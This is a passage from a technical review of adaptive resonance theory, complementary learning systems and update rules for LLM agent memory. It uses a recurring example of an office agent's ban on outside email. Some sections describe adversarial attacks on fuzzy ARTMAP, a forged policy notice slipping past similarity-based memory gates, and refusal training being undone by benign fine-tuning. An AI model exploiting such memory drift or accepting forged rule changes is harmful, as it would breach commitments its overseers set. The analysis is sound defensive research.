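With two features and vigilance 0.75, the sides of a category's rectangle can total at most 0.5. Category 1's sides already total 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the next input is (0.4, 0.7), expanding category 1 to cover it would bring the total to 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The match is only 0.70, below the required 0.75, so the input starts category 2.

The bound matters most when change comes in small steps. A simpler memory with one feature might accept any input within 0.2 of its stored value, then move that value halfway towards the input. Starting from 0.9, the inputs 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 would move it to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Each input passes the test, but the original 0.9 would now fail it. Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen discuss a method of this kind, which Moore analysed in 1989, and report that its categories can cycle endlessly. Fuzzy ART with a comparable limit (vigilance 0.8) would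 extend its box from 0.9 down to 0.7 and then reject 0.6, because it measures the whole range the category has covered.

Complement coding is essential here. Without it, a category that had stored (0.9, 0.8) would shrink to (0.3, 0.3) after absorbing that input. The input that created the category would then match it at only 0.6/1.7 = 0.35. Because learning can only lower weights, those of old categories end up near zero, where few inputs match them, and the network keeps creating new categories. In a simulation with random points in a square and vigilance 0.4, eight boxes eventually covered the whole square when the inputs were complement coded, but the same points without the coding kept producing new categories.

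The bound also limits only the sum of the sides, so a category can still cover both values of a feature that a commitment depends on. Suppose an office agent described each request by 20 yes-or-no features, and a rule against outside email depended on the one that recorded whether the recipient works for the company. At vigilance 0.9 the sides may add up to 2. A category formed from internal emails could then absorb an external one that agreed with it on the other 19 features, since the match would be 0.95. Afterwards both weights for the recipient's employer would be zero, and that feature would no longer affect membership of the category.

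The theory also allows a stricter design. In the general algorithm that Brito da Silva and colleagues describe, a category may have to pass several match tests before it can learn. A separate test on the recipient's employer, with vigilance at 1, would limit the category's side length for that feature to 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, so the category could never widen along it. But someone would have to know in advance which features need this protection.

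### What the stability results prove

Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen prove that in fuzzy ART with complement coding and fast learning, weights can only decrease and every box stays within the bound, whatever the inputs and their order. Because a weight can't fall below zero, each one must settle at some value rather than cycle endlessly. Brito da Silva and colleagues define stability similarly, requiring that a category that has changed never return to an earlier value and that an endless stream of inputs produce only a finite number of categories.

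A stronger result holds when α is close to zero. After the network has seen each item of a finite set once, showing the items again changes nothing. A category's box contains every input the category has learned, and when one of those inputs returns, the choice function scores the smallest box containing it highest. That box passed the vigilance test when it last grew, so it passes again, and it doesn't need to grow because the input is already inside it. With a learning rate below 1, the network may need to see inputs several times before it settles.

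*Deep ARTMAP* (Melton, Brito da Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes ART algorithms as "typically immune to catastrophic forgetting". This is fair for the weights, but an old input can still end up in a different category. Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen mention the possibility in passing, and the running example can produce it. Category 1 covers (0.9, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.7), while category 2 holds the single point (0.4, 0.7). The input (0.6, 0.55) then arrives. It matches category 1 at 0.725, which is too low, and category 2 at 0.825, so category 2 stretches to a box with corners at (0.4, 0.55) and the earlier input (0.6, 0.7).

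The old input (0.6, 0.7) is now at a corner of both boxes. Category 2 has the smaller box, with sides adding up to 0.35 rather than 0.4, so if that input appears again, the network will put it in category 2, even though category 1 learned from it and hasn't changed since. Comparing category 1 with a backup copy would show no difference. A rule can lose cases in the same way when an agent learns a new concept that fits them more closely.

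The theorem also assumes that vigilance and the meaning of the features stay the same. Lowering vigilance later loosens the bound on every existing box. If an agent's developer replaced the model that turns text into embeddings, new inputs would have different coordinates from the stored boxes.

### How a wrong prediction sharpens a category

Fuzzy ART groups inputs by resemblance alone, but things that look alike can require different responses. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1991), in *ARTMAP*, give the example of a person who has learned to recognise bananas mainly by shape and associates them with a certain taste. A green banana fits the category but tastes different. The surprise draws the person's attention to colour, and they form a new category for green bananas without changing the general category or its link to the usual taste.

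ARTMAP uses two ART networks and a map between them. One network groups the inputs, the other groups the correct answers, and the map links each input category to an answer. When the winning category predicts the wrong answer, the system raises vigilance just above the current match, so the category fails the vigilance test. The system then keeps searching until it finds or creates a category with the right answer. This procedure is called match tracking.

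Suppose category 1 holds only (0.9, 0.8) and predicts "edible", and vigilance starts at 0.75. A mushroom described by (0.6, 0.7) matches category 1 at 0.80, so the system predicts that the mushroom is edible, but it turns out to be poisonous. The system raises vigilance to slightly more than 0.80, so category 1 no longer matches well enough, and creates category 2 at (0.6, 0.7) with the answer "poisonous". Vigilance then returns to its baseline of 0.75 before the next input. If the same mushroom appears again, the system selects category 2, which fits it exactly. Category 1 is still the single point (0.9, 0.8), whereas plain fuzzy ART would have stretched it to cover the poisonous mushroom.

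Vigilance rises only enough to correct each error, so categories stay as broad as they can without causing errors. *Fuzzy ARTMAP* (1992), which extends the method to features with intermediate values, describes this as jointly minimising predictive error and maximising generalisation.

The baseline determines how the system handles unfamiliar inputs. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds tested ARTMAP on 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms, each with 22 observable features such as odour and cap colour. At a baseline of 0, the system had to classify every mushroom, however poor the match. At 0.7, it gave no answer if the best category matched less than 70% of the mushroom's features. The table shows averages over ten runs on mushrooms the system had not trained on.

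| Training examples | Wrong, baseline 0 | Categories | Wrong, baseline 0.7 | No answer | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 26.9% | 1–5 | 0.4% | 58.5% | 3–5 |
| 30 | 12.4% | 4–6 | 0.9% | 36.8% | 14–18 |
| 125 | 4.4% | 5–14 | 0.7% | 16.1% | 33–37 |
| 500 | 1.6% | 9–22 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 48–64 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 11–22 | 0.00% | 0.02% | 61–73 |

A cautious baseline kept errors below about 1% even after five examples, but it left many cases unanswered early on and created several times as many categories later. That tradeoff looks worthwhile where mistakes are serious, as with poisonous mushrooms or emails that can't be unsent. An agent could treat "no answer" as a reason to ask its user.

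However, match tracking works only if something reports the mistake. The mushroom database supplied the right answer for every training example. The office agent gets no such signal when it sends Northgate a schedule, so an ARTMAP system in its place would behave like plain fuzzy ART and widen its category up to the bound.

### Order, category growth and noise

Fuzzy ART's results depend on the order of its inputs. At vigilance 0.75, a network given (0.9, 0.8), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.4, 0.7) in that order groups the first two together. In the reverse order, it groups (0.4, 0.7) with (0.6, 0.7) and gives (0.9, 0.8) its own category, because the middle input joins whichever neighbour came first.

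The effect can be large early in learning. After ARTMAP learned from five randomly chosen mushrooms, its accuracy on the rest ranged from 51.8%, when all five happened to be edible, to 94.2%. The effect also led to different categories with similar accuracy. With 125 examples, one run ended with nine categories and 96.4% accuracy, and another with four categories and 96.0%. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds reply that all their systems eventually reached 100%. That is reassuring for a fixed set of mushrooms with known answers, but less so for an agent whose tasks keep changing and rarely come with a right answer.

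Other approaches try to reduce the dependence on input order. The documentation for the software library AdaptiveResonanceLib, *Adaptive Resonance Theory (ART)*, recommends shuffling the training data, but an agent can't shuffle experiences it hasn't had yet. Brito da Silva and colleagues describe biased ARTMAP, a variant that temporarily shifts its focus among the features after a wrong prediction. This helps only when errors are detected. For safety commitments, some priority for earlier inputs may even be useful, since a rule installed on the first day should have a stronger claim on borderline cases than a habit acquired later. But fuzzy ART gives the same priority to any early input, including an unimportant one.

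The second common complaint is that adaptive resonance networks form too many categories. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) trained fuzzy ARTMAP at vigilance 0.9 on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, and it formed about 56,000 categories. It classified 94.9% of new digits correctly but came close to memorising its training set. French's observation that sparse networks forget less but generalise less well applies here in an extreme form, because each input changes only one category.

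Complement coding removes one cause of this growth, but noise can also cause it. Carpenter acknowledges that letting only the winning category learn from each input keeps memories stable but can multiply categories when the network learns fast from noisy data. Carpenter's remedy, distributed ART, spreads each change over several categories according to how active they are. Carpenter, Grossberg and Reynolds (1995) instead had fuzzy ARTMAP learn a fixed number of categories, then adjust their weights gradually. This limits storage, but once the system has learned that number of categories, it can't add one for something new.

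Users can also lower vigilance, but then each category may drift further. Brito da Silva and colleagues remark that ART users have to choose the vigilance instead of the number of categories. Anyone who applies the vigilance test to an agent's notes must also choose a value, and the theory doesn't provide the right one.

Noise can also do harm when a faulty input passes the test. With fast learning, one such input can stretch a box permanently, because boxes never shrink. Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen suggest learning quickly when a category is new and slowly afterwards. If β drops to 0.1 once category 1 exists, the input (0.6, 0.7) changes its weights from (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) to (0.87, 0.79, 0.1, 0.2), a tenth of the full change. A single stray input then has little effect, while a feature that keeps varying still reshapes the category. An error that recurs often enough will also still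 push the box towards its limit.

Gaussian ART replaces the box with a bell-shaped region centred on the average of the inputs it has learned. An outlier then moves the average a little instead of setting a new edge. But the average can keep moving as the inputs change, so the bound on boxes doesn't apply.

Fuzzy ART's boxes can only grow, which keeps old categories from cycling but also from recovering after a mistake. A method that Salzberg published in 1990 lets boxes shrink so that the network can undo mistakes, but Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen point out that the method loses fuzzy ART's stability because of this. ARTMAP can work around a category that has grown too wide by placing a smaller one with a different answer inside it, but again only after something has reported the error.

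### When the inputs are hostile

The stability theorem holds for any sequence of inputs, including one chosen by an attacker. It guarantees that learning stabilizes, but not that the resulting categories are correct. Cairns and colleagues studied attacks on fuzzy ARTMAP when the system trains on each image once and keeps no copies. They assumed the attacker could inspect the trained network and make limited changes to the images it had to classify. With the largest changes they tested, the undefended networks misclassified the great majority of images they had previously classified correctly.

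The researchers then added altered images, correctly labelled, to the training stream. Most versions of this defence had mixed results, and the number of categories often roughly doubled. On one dataset they examined closely, the boxes of different classes also overlapped more. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, so a routine test wouldn't have revealed the problem. The best defence introduced mild alterations first and trained only on altered images that the network misclassified, but the networks still misclassified more than half of the strongly altered images.

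The match score also became unreliable. Before the extra training, altered images tended to match their categories slightly less well than genuine ones, so a system could have used a low match as a warning. Afterwards, on the dataset Cairns and colleagues examined, altered images tended to match better than genuine ones, and a filter based on match did worse than chance. New categories may have contributed, because a category built from an altered image matches that image perfectly until the category widens. The researchers conclude that anyone who uses match to decide when a system should refuse or ask for help must recalibrate the threshold after such training.

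These attacks altered pixels in small images, while an agent's memory mostly takes in text. But vigilance measures resemblance in both cases, and an attacker can imitate whatever a memory already accepts. A forged policy notice that copied the form of the compliance officer's earlier amendments would match closely, so the agent would need to know who sent it in order to reject it.

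## Why do brains pair a fast memory with a slow one, and does the design carry over to agents?

An adaptive resonance network protects old learning by keeping its categories separate, which also limits how much learning in one category can benefit another. Brains seem to both protect and share what they learn by using two memories that learn at different speeds. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, stores single experiences quickly. In their account, the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, then learns slowly as those experiences are repeatedly reactivated.

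The theory grew out of research on amnesia. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described a patient, HM, who had lost large parts of the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue in an operation. HM could hardly form new memories of facts and events and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but older memories and general intelligence seemed intact. Similarly, in later experiments, rats that lost the hippocampus within a day of learning something performed at chance, while rats that lost it later did much better. Something must therefore build up outside the hippocampus after learning, because a longer wait before the damage would never help if the brain simply made two copies of each memory and let one fade. Researchers call this process consolidation.

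*What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016) explains why neither memory would be enough alone. An animal that meets a lion at a watering hole needs to learn from that one encounter to avoid the place. Storing that lesson in the neocortex at once could damage what the animal knows about less dangerous species. The hippocampus avoids this problem by giving even similar experiences very different patterns of activity (pattern separation). It can later restore a whole experience from a part of it, such as the sight of the watering hole. But its capacity is limited, and it generalises poorly because it stores similar events as if they had little in common.

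*Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex* (Fontaine and Alexandre, 2025) supports the need for a separate store. Its simulated neocortex could complete half-hidden images of digits after training on 64 images. After training on about 10,000, it had learned what digits generally look like but could no longer recall the individual images well.

### Teaching a network about penguins

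McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly illustrated the theory with a small network that David Rumelhart had designed. It learns facts about eight living things: two trees, two flowers, two birds and two fish. Given "canary" and "can", for example, it should answer "grow, move, fly, sing". After 200 passes through the facts, its internal representations separated plants from animals. After 500, they also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. The network learned these groups without anyone programming them in, because the members of each group required similar answers.

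This shared structure lets the network infer facts it wasn't taught. The researchers taught it only that a sparrow is a bird, mixing this fact with the old ones. The network then also gave correct answers about what sparrows can do and what they have, wherever the two birds it already knew were alike.

They then taught it about penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly. In focused training, the network saw only the penguin facts, over and over. It learned them quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as things that swim and don't fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because fish do swim, but its answers about birds became much worse. In interleaved training, the penguin facts were mixed in with all the old ones. The network took much longer to learn them, but it did so with hardly any damage to what it already knew.

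In this theory, the hippocampus makes interleaving possible. It holds the new experience and reactivates it at intervals, so the neocortex processes it many times among other experiences. Replay in artificial networks works the same way.

### Why the slow memory has to be slow

McClelland and colleagues give two reasons for small steps, and the first is statistical. Suppose a connection *w* tracks the average of some quantity *x*, such as how often two features occur together. After each experience, it moves a fraction ε of the way towards the new value:

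$$w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon\,(x - w)$$

If ε is 1, the latest experience replaces everything before it. If ε is 0.1, *w* is a running average. When experiences are independent, the variance of that average settles at ε/(2 − ε) times the variance of a single observation, which is one nineteenth. The second reason to learn slowly is that the best change to one connection depends on all the others, so large simultaneous changes can undo one another.

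The same equation shows that slow learning can't protect a habit that is missing from the replayed episodes. Let *w* = 1 stand for a firm habit of checking the recipient before sending an email, and suppose every replayed episode shows an email going out without a check, so *x* is always 0. With ε at 0.01, the habit's strength falls to 0.37 after 100 replays and 0.05 after 300. If one replay in five includes the check, the strength settles near 0.2. Small steps alone only delay the loss, though a real network can do better if it can tell apart the situations that call for a check.

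McClelland and colleagues describe a related problem in the brain. Features that many experiences share consolidate easily, while arbitrary details take longer and may fade from the hippocampus before they consolidate. They add that even an arbitrary item met only once can consolidate if the brain reactivates it often enough. Company rules are mostly arbitrary in this sense. For example, an agent couldn't work out a $100 limit on purchases from general knowledge about offices.

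### Facts that fit are quick to learn

The 1995 theory implied that the neocortex always learns slowly, but Tse and colleagues challenged this with experiments on rats. *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems* (McClelland, 2013) describes how the rats learned over several weeks that each of six flavours meant food at a certain place in an arena. The researchers then replaced two of these flavour-place pairs with new ones for a single session. A day later, the rats searched in the right places for the new flavours. After another day, the researchers destroyed the hippocampus in some of the rats. After recovering, these rats still remembered both the new pairs and the old ones, but they couldn't learn any more. In an unfamiliar arena, even healthy rats showed no improvement after one session with two new pairs.

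A schema is psychologists' term for an organised body of knowledge, such as the rats' map of the arena. According to *Motor cortical areas facilitate schema-mediated integration of new motor information into memory*, studies have repeatedly found that people remember material better when it fits a schema, with stimuli ranging from faces paired with houses to film clips.

McClelland went back to Rumelhart's network to see whether it could account for this. This time the new animal was a trout that swims like other fish, a cardinal that flies like other birds, or the penguin. With the same learning rate and no interleaving, the network learned the trout and the cardinal quickly and with little harm to its other knowledge. It learned only the penguin slowly and with serious harm. The theory therefore had to be corrected to say that fast learning in the slow memory is dangerous mainly when the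 new material conflicts with what is already there.

For an agent with commitments, an easy fit with existing knowledge is a poor sign that a new concept is safe to consolidate. Northgate's people come to project meetings, so they fit the office agent's schema of a colleague, and colleagues receive internal documents. A learner that works like Rumelhart's network would infer that Northgate's people receive them too, just as that network inferred what sparrows can do. The agent should instead learn them as an exception, like penguins among birds, because they behave like colleagues in most respects but mustn't receive the company's email.

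A schema can also make memories less detailed. *Schemas provide a scaffold for neocortical integration of new memories over time* reports that people's memory of objects paired with scenes became coarser over three days only when the object suited the scene. An exception depends on the details that set a case apart from its schema.

### Which memories should reach the slow store?

Kumaran and colleagues also revised the theory's account of replay. In their version, reward, novelty and goals can make some experiences replay more often than others, regardless of how often they occur in daily life. One meeting with a lion could then affect learning more than a hundred quiet visits to the watering hole. A designer could likewise have an agent replay a rule far more often than it comes up at work.

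In *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems*, Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) question whether every memory should be consolidated. In their model, a "teacher" represents the environment and produces examples that mix a regular pattern with noise. A "notebook" stores the examples exactly, as the hippocampus might, and replays them to a "student", which represents the neocortex. When the examples contained no noise, more replay always improved the student's predictions of new cases. With moderate noise, the predictions improved and then got worse as the student began to memorise the noise. When noise dominated, any consolidation could make the predictions worse.

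They conclude that consolidation should stop when it no longer helps with new cases. One way to find that point is to keep a tenth of the stored examples out of the replay and stop when the student's errors on them start to rise. The notebook still holds the details that consolidation leaves out. If a girl spends a day at a lake with her father, what she learns about birds should reach the neocortex, but the fact that his shirt matched the strawberries should not.

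Arbitrary facts can pass this test if they are reliable. No general principle implies that Paris is the capital of France, but the fact will hold in every future case. Sun and colleagues also warn against treating frequency as a sign of reliability, because a learner that did so would absorb common misinformation and neglect rare good advice.

The criterion has a gap for commitments, because it measures how well a memory predicts events, and a rule states what is allowed. If half the staff ignore the ban on outside email, "people here write to Northgate" predicts what the staff do better than the ban does, even though the ban still applies. An agent would need another reason to keep the ban, such as a record of who issued it.

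### Two stores in an agent

Dorovatas and colleagues propose a version of the theory for agents. While working, the agent stores experiences in a long-term memory outside the model and retrieves them as needed. Periodically, while idle, it replays selected memories to train the core model. These updates should be infrequent and are meant to improve the model's general abilities rather than make it memorise its history. This is a research framework, and no finished system yet implements all of it.

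With this design, the office agent would wait before deciding what Northgate is. It would first record separate facts with their dates and sources: Northgate is a contractor, was present at Tuesday's meeting, and is listed in the calendar. It could use these facts the same day. Before anything reached the slow store, a test would check whether the concept "partner firm" helps with cases the agent hasn't seen and whether using it would change who receives email. The concept would enter the replay mix, along with old material, only after this test. This waiting period is also one of the protections discussed later.

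The old material that the agent replays has to include its safety commitments. An ordinary week of office work may contain no harmful requests, so replaying it would rehearse scheduling and filing but none of the trained refusals. Stated rules can also be lost. If the agent replays only successful tasks, the ban on outside email never reaches the weights, because an unsent message leaves no episode to replay. If the agent then clears old records to save space, the ban can end up in neither store.

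Many agents consolidate memory by having a language model rewrite a file of lessons. The file is meant to last, but it may not count as a slow store, because nothing makes the rewriting gradual. Each rewrite can act like a step with ε equal to 1 in the equation above, and the model may replace a sentence that summarised fifty episodes because of one new episode.

### When agents rewrite their lessons

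*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* shows that repeatedly updating an agent's memory can make the agent worse even when every experience is sound. The researchers chose 19 puzzles that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had solved without any memory. The puzzles came from ARC-AGI, a test in which the solver works out a rule for transforming coloured grids. The researchers gave the model the correct solutions and had it write lessons from them, updating its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from the whole set at once, it still solved 100%, even after refreshing them for 50 rounds.

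Choosing puzzles because a model has solved them can exaggerate a later drop in its success rate, since some of the successes may have been lucky. A larger repetition gives a better estimate of the drop. On 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least once in ten attempts without memory, its average success rate was 58.5%. With the notes, the rate was 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten. After ten rounds, it failed 13 of the 33 puzzles in all ten attempts.

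The gap mentioned earlier between rewritten notes and raw records comes from an experiment on the same kind of puzzles. It also tested three kinds of update that fall between these two, to find what causes the damage.

| What the model may do at each update | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons in place | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
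| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

Letting a model see its old lessons while it writes new ones seems to do at least as much damage as rewriting in place, which the paper calls the most damaging single step. Banning rewrites while leaving the old lessons in view gained 6.8 points, and hiding those lessons gained a further 20. A model that can read its earlier mistakes seems to tend to repeat them in new lessons, even when it leaves the old text alone.

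The timing of consolidation also matters. When the model could keep a raw record, delete it or write a lesson, it mostly kept records. Its store covered all six types of puzzle in the stream only after 568 examples. When it was forced to write lessons after every eight examples, it often merged puzzles of different types. This supports the theory that experiences should stay separate until their common structure is clear.

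Stronger models have the same problem. The researchers gave a coding agent full control over its own notes and ran it with four recent models. All four improved at first but had declined by step 400. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and then fell to 68%. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28% to 40% to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still better than its score without memory.

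Raw records aren't always better than written lessons. On AppWorld, a set of tasks with simulated phone apps, one method of writing lessons scored 74% with Claude Haiku 4.5, while the best store of records scored 70%. Records also pile up until an agent can't read them all. But keeping the original is especially useful for a commitment, because someone can then check whether a summary has changed it, for example from "never email anyone outside the company" to "be careful with outside email".

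### Writing experience into the weights

Two systems from 2026 come closer to the brain's arrangement because their slow memory is stored in weights. Both use a low-rank adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay unchanged.

Suri and Manocha (2026), in *Instant Weight-Space Consolidation for Long-Term Memory in LLMs*, present CLAM, which produces its adapter without training the model on the user's conversations. A second network, trained in advance, reads each session and updates a fixed number of memory slots:

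$$Q_t = \mathrm{LN}\big((1 - g_t)\,Q_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t\big)$$

Here *Q* is the content of the slots, *x* is what the network has drawn from the new session, and LN rescales the result. The gate *g* works like ε in the earlier equation, except that the network sets it separately for each slot. A slot keeps its content when *g* is near 0 and takes on the new material when *g* is near 1. The network then converts the slots into an adapter. CLAM also searches the stored text of past sessions for exact names and dates.

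The two stores complemented each other on a benchmark of 1,540 questions about long conversations. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered 22.0% correctly with the adapter alone, 40.6% with the text search alone and 51.6% with both. On a second benchmark, adding the adapter raised accuracy by only 1.8 points, well within the margin of error. On that benchmark's questions about facts that had changed, the adapter seemed to reduce accuracy, which fell from 62.1% to 55.2% with Qwen3-4B and from 62.1% to 51.7% with Gemma-2-2B. Those drops amount to two and three questions, so they may be due to chance, but a slow store that keeps an outdated fact would produce the same pattern.

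CLAM's training data includes events that contradict earlier ones, and the right answer is always the latest value. That makes sense for a user's address. But if the network treats rules the same way, a passing remark that "we can email partners now" could override the compliance officer's ban on emailing them, because nothing in the gate represents who was entitled to change it.

Han (2026), in *EVAF*, uses a gate that decides which experiences enter the adapter at all:

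$$P_{\text{write}} = \sigma\big(k_v(V - \tau_v)\big)\cdot\sigma\big(k_s(S - \tau_s)\big)$$

*V* is the emotional charge of a passage, as rated by a separate program, and *S* is how surprising the passage is to the model. The function σ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 that passes one half at the threshold τ, and *k* sets how sharply it rises. The chance of entering the slow store is the product of the two numbers, so a passage needs to be both emotional and surprising to have a good chance. A company rule might score 0.9 for surprise but, as a flat administrative sentence, only 0.1 for emotion, which gives it a 9% chance. An angry and unexpected message from a client would have a much higher chance.

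The gate typically admitted 3 to 8 of 210 turns. EVAF then trained the adapter briefly on the admitted passages, while replaying earlier ones and penalizing large departures from the old weights. In the reference runs on four models, all 22 updates made the model better at predicting the admitted passages. Keeping old knowledge was harder, as settings tuned on the 124-million-weight GPT-2 caused catastrophic forgetting in larger models until Han adjusted them. Han also tested whether GPT-2 would mention facts about its assigned persona without being asked. It did so 54% of the time, up from 1% before, but the result varied too much across four runs to be statistically significant.

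None of these three studies includes safety among its main results. The study of faulty memories measured task success, CLAM's benchmarks test recall, and EVAF's measures concern surprise and persona. Whether either adapter weakens refusals is therefore unknown, but worth testing given the earlier finding that harmless maths problems can undo refusal training. EVAF's replay draws on the agent's own past, which may contain no refusals. CLAM and EVAF both leave the original weights intact, so a developer could put the same harmful requests to the model with and without its adapter, and remove the adapter if it made the answers worse.

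## Do the update rules in today's agent memories separate valid changes from noise?

When an agent's weights are frozen, everything it learns goes into its external store. For each new item, the system must decide whether to add it, merge it with an old one, delete something, or ignore it. Most current systems decide by how similar the item is to what is already stored, or they leave the decision to a language model. Neither approach establishes who is entitled to make a change.

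The simplest systems append everything. *SAGE* (Wang, Brahma and Henao, 2026) describes two popular systems that do more. In Mem0, a language model extracts facts from the conversation, and the program looks up the most similar stored facts. The model then chooses whether to add the new fact, update or delete an old one, or do nothing. A-Mem saves each item as a note with keywords, tags and a description of its context. A model links the note to similar ones and may rewrite their descriptions, which can shift the meaning of an old rule.

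Carelessly merging two accurate records can corrupt them. Wang and colleagues give the example of combining "flight departs at 8 am" with "meeting starts at 8 am".

### Two memories built on adaptive resonance theory

Two systems presented at AAAI 2026 apply the vigilance test to agents. One, *MemoryART* (Dai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), is designed for medical assistants. It splits conversations into events, describes each event in several channels, such as a summary and the people involved, and groups the events into episodes, each with a prototype. If a new event is similar enough to a prototype to pass the vigilance threshold, it joins that episode and the program updates the prototype. Otherwise it starts a new episode.

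Fuzzy ART's limit on drift doesn't automatically apply to MemoryART. The limit depends on complement coding and on weights that can only decrease, but MemoryART lets each channel use its own measure of similarity.

To test MemoryART, Dai and colleagues had language models write medical histories of 20 to 30 consultations each. On questions that required combining several consultations, MemoryART gave the best answers with four of the five models. On multiple-choice diagnosis, it scored between 84% and 86%, compared with 80% to 84% for the same models without a memory system. The other memory systems never exceeded 75%, possibly because they retrieved irrelevant material that misled the model. These tasks measure recall and reasoning, so they don't show whether MemoryART would reject a false update.

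*ARTEM*, by Tan, Subagdja and Tan, uses vigilance differently, keeping it at its maximum of 1 while storing the time, place, people and content of each event. Like fuzzy ART at that setting, the system stores each distinct event separately and forms no general concepts. It lowers vigilance slightly only when searching its memory.

ARTEM was tested on a synthetic book of 200 chapters. It almost always recognised when a question matched no event in the book, scoring 0.95 out of 1. It scored 0.59 on putting events in order, compared with 0.29 for the best language model that read the book directly. The results leave out 52 of the 600 questions, mostly because they exceeded a length limit. The questions cover what happened and when, but not which of two conflicting statements the agent should act on.

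### How SAGE decides what is new

Having a language model judge every new fact is slow and expensive. SAGE is a write gate that settles most cases with arithmetic. It compares the embedding *c* of a candidate fact with the embeddings *m* of all *N* stored facts. Every embedding has length 1, so the product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The gate combines these similarities into one density score:

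$$s(c) = \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\kappa\, m_i\cdot c}\right)$$

The exponential gives the closest memories most of the weight. The program estimates κ from how tightly the stored embeddings cluster, and a larger κ makes the score more sensitive to small differences. Novelty is then ν = (1 − *s*)/2, and the gate compares it with a threshold τ:

- If ν is at least τ + 0.025, the program adds the fact.
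- If ν is between τ and τ + 0.025, a language model merges the fact with a stored one.
- If ν is below τ, the program ignores the fact.

The threshold adapts to how crowded the store is. With *D* for the number of memories divided by the volume their embeddings span, its target value is

$$\tau^{*} = 0.025 + 0.25\,e^{-2D}$$

In a crowded store, new facts tend to be close to old ones, so the program lowers the threshold, τ, to avoid discarding too many. When τ is at its highest, 0.275, the gate discards any fact with a density score above 0.45, and when τ is at its lowest, 0.025, it discards only those above 0.95. The program changes τ gradually so that a few new memories can't shift it abruptly.

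Suppose the store holds 100 facts, κ is 50 and τ is 0.05. The gate ignores candidates that score above 0.90 and sends those between 0.85 and 0.90 to a model. A candidate with a similarity of 0.96 to one stored fact, and much less to the rest, scores 0.96 − ln(100)/50 ≈ 0.87, so a model examines it. If it were that similar to ten stored facts, it would score 0.96 − ln(10)/50 ≈ 0.91, and the gate would ignore it without consulting a model.

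This could keep legitimate amendments out of memory. Suppose ten notes in the office agent's store repeat the ban on outside email, and the compliance officer's exemption for partner firms has a similarity of 0.96 to each of them. The gate would ignore the exemption because the store repeats the ban so often. But if the agent's own conclusion that Northgate belongs to the team resembled no stored note, the gate would add it without checking it. Both outcomes follow from the formula, but Wang and colleagues didn't test such cases.

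On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about ten long conversations, SAGE's answers had more words in common with the reference answers, on average, than Mem0's did. This held for all seven small open models in the comparison. Only 3% to 11% of candidate facts needed a model to merge them. With GPT-4o-mini, the cost of writing the memories fell from $1.24 to $0.36, while accuracy fell from 53.5% to 52.2%. Accuracy on questions about time fell more, from 42.7% to 35.4%.

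The threshold also matters a lot. With one model, the word-overlap score was 32.4 at a fixed threshold of 0.10 but 4.8 at 0.30. The adaptive threshold reached 31.2 without anyone choosing a fixed value for that model.

SAGE and fuzzy ART both create a new entry when nothing in memory is close enough to the input, but they treat close matches in opposite ways. In fuzzy ART, an input that passes the vigilance test can modify the matching category. SAGE discards very close matches, so repetition can't change a stored fact. It lets a model edit stored text only when the match falls in the narrow uncertain band between new and very close.

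Fuzzy ART limits a category's total width, but those edits have no equivalent limit. A model could merge a note with a slightly broader one, then merge the result with an even broader one, with each candidate falling within the band when it arrived. SAGE also has nothing like match tracking, which makes ARTMAP's categories more specific after a wrong prediction.

### A rule and its negation can look alike

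These gates work only if similar embeddings indicate similar meanings. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) includes an example where they do not. It compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a negated version and with a paraphrase that human raters considered almost equivalent. Eight of nine embedding models placed the original closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. One model gave the negation a similarity score of 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.82.

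Cao then compared many sentence pairs. In 99% of pairs about unrelated things, the original sentence was closer to its own negation than to the other sentence, which is unsurprising because a negated sentence keeps nearly all the words. But the negation was also closer in 52% of pairs that raters had judged roughly similar, and in 23% of those they had judged nearly equivalent.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports the same problem with facts for an agent's memory. It measured the similarity of 98 labelled pairs:

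| Relation to the stored fact | Pairs | Average similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 32 | 0.80 | 0.49–1.00 |
| Contradiction | 22 | 0.81 | 0.53–1.00 |
| Should merge with it | 22 | 0.94 | 0.88–0.99 |
| New | 22 | 0.48 | 0.41–0.61 |

The difference between duplicates and contradictions is negligible, but they overlap enough to matter. Whatever threshold the researchers chose for recognising duplicates, at least a third of the pairs above it were not duplicates. Precision was therefore at most two-thirds, and they had wanted 95% before letting a program act on the result automatically.

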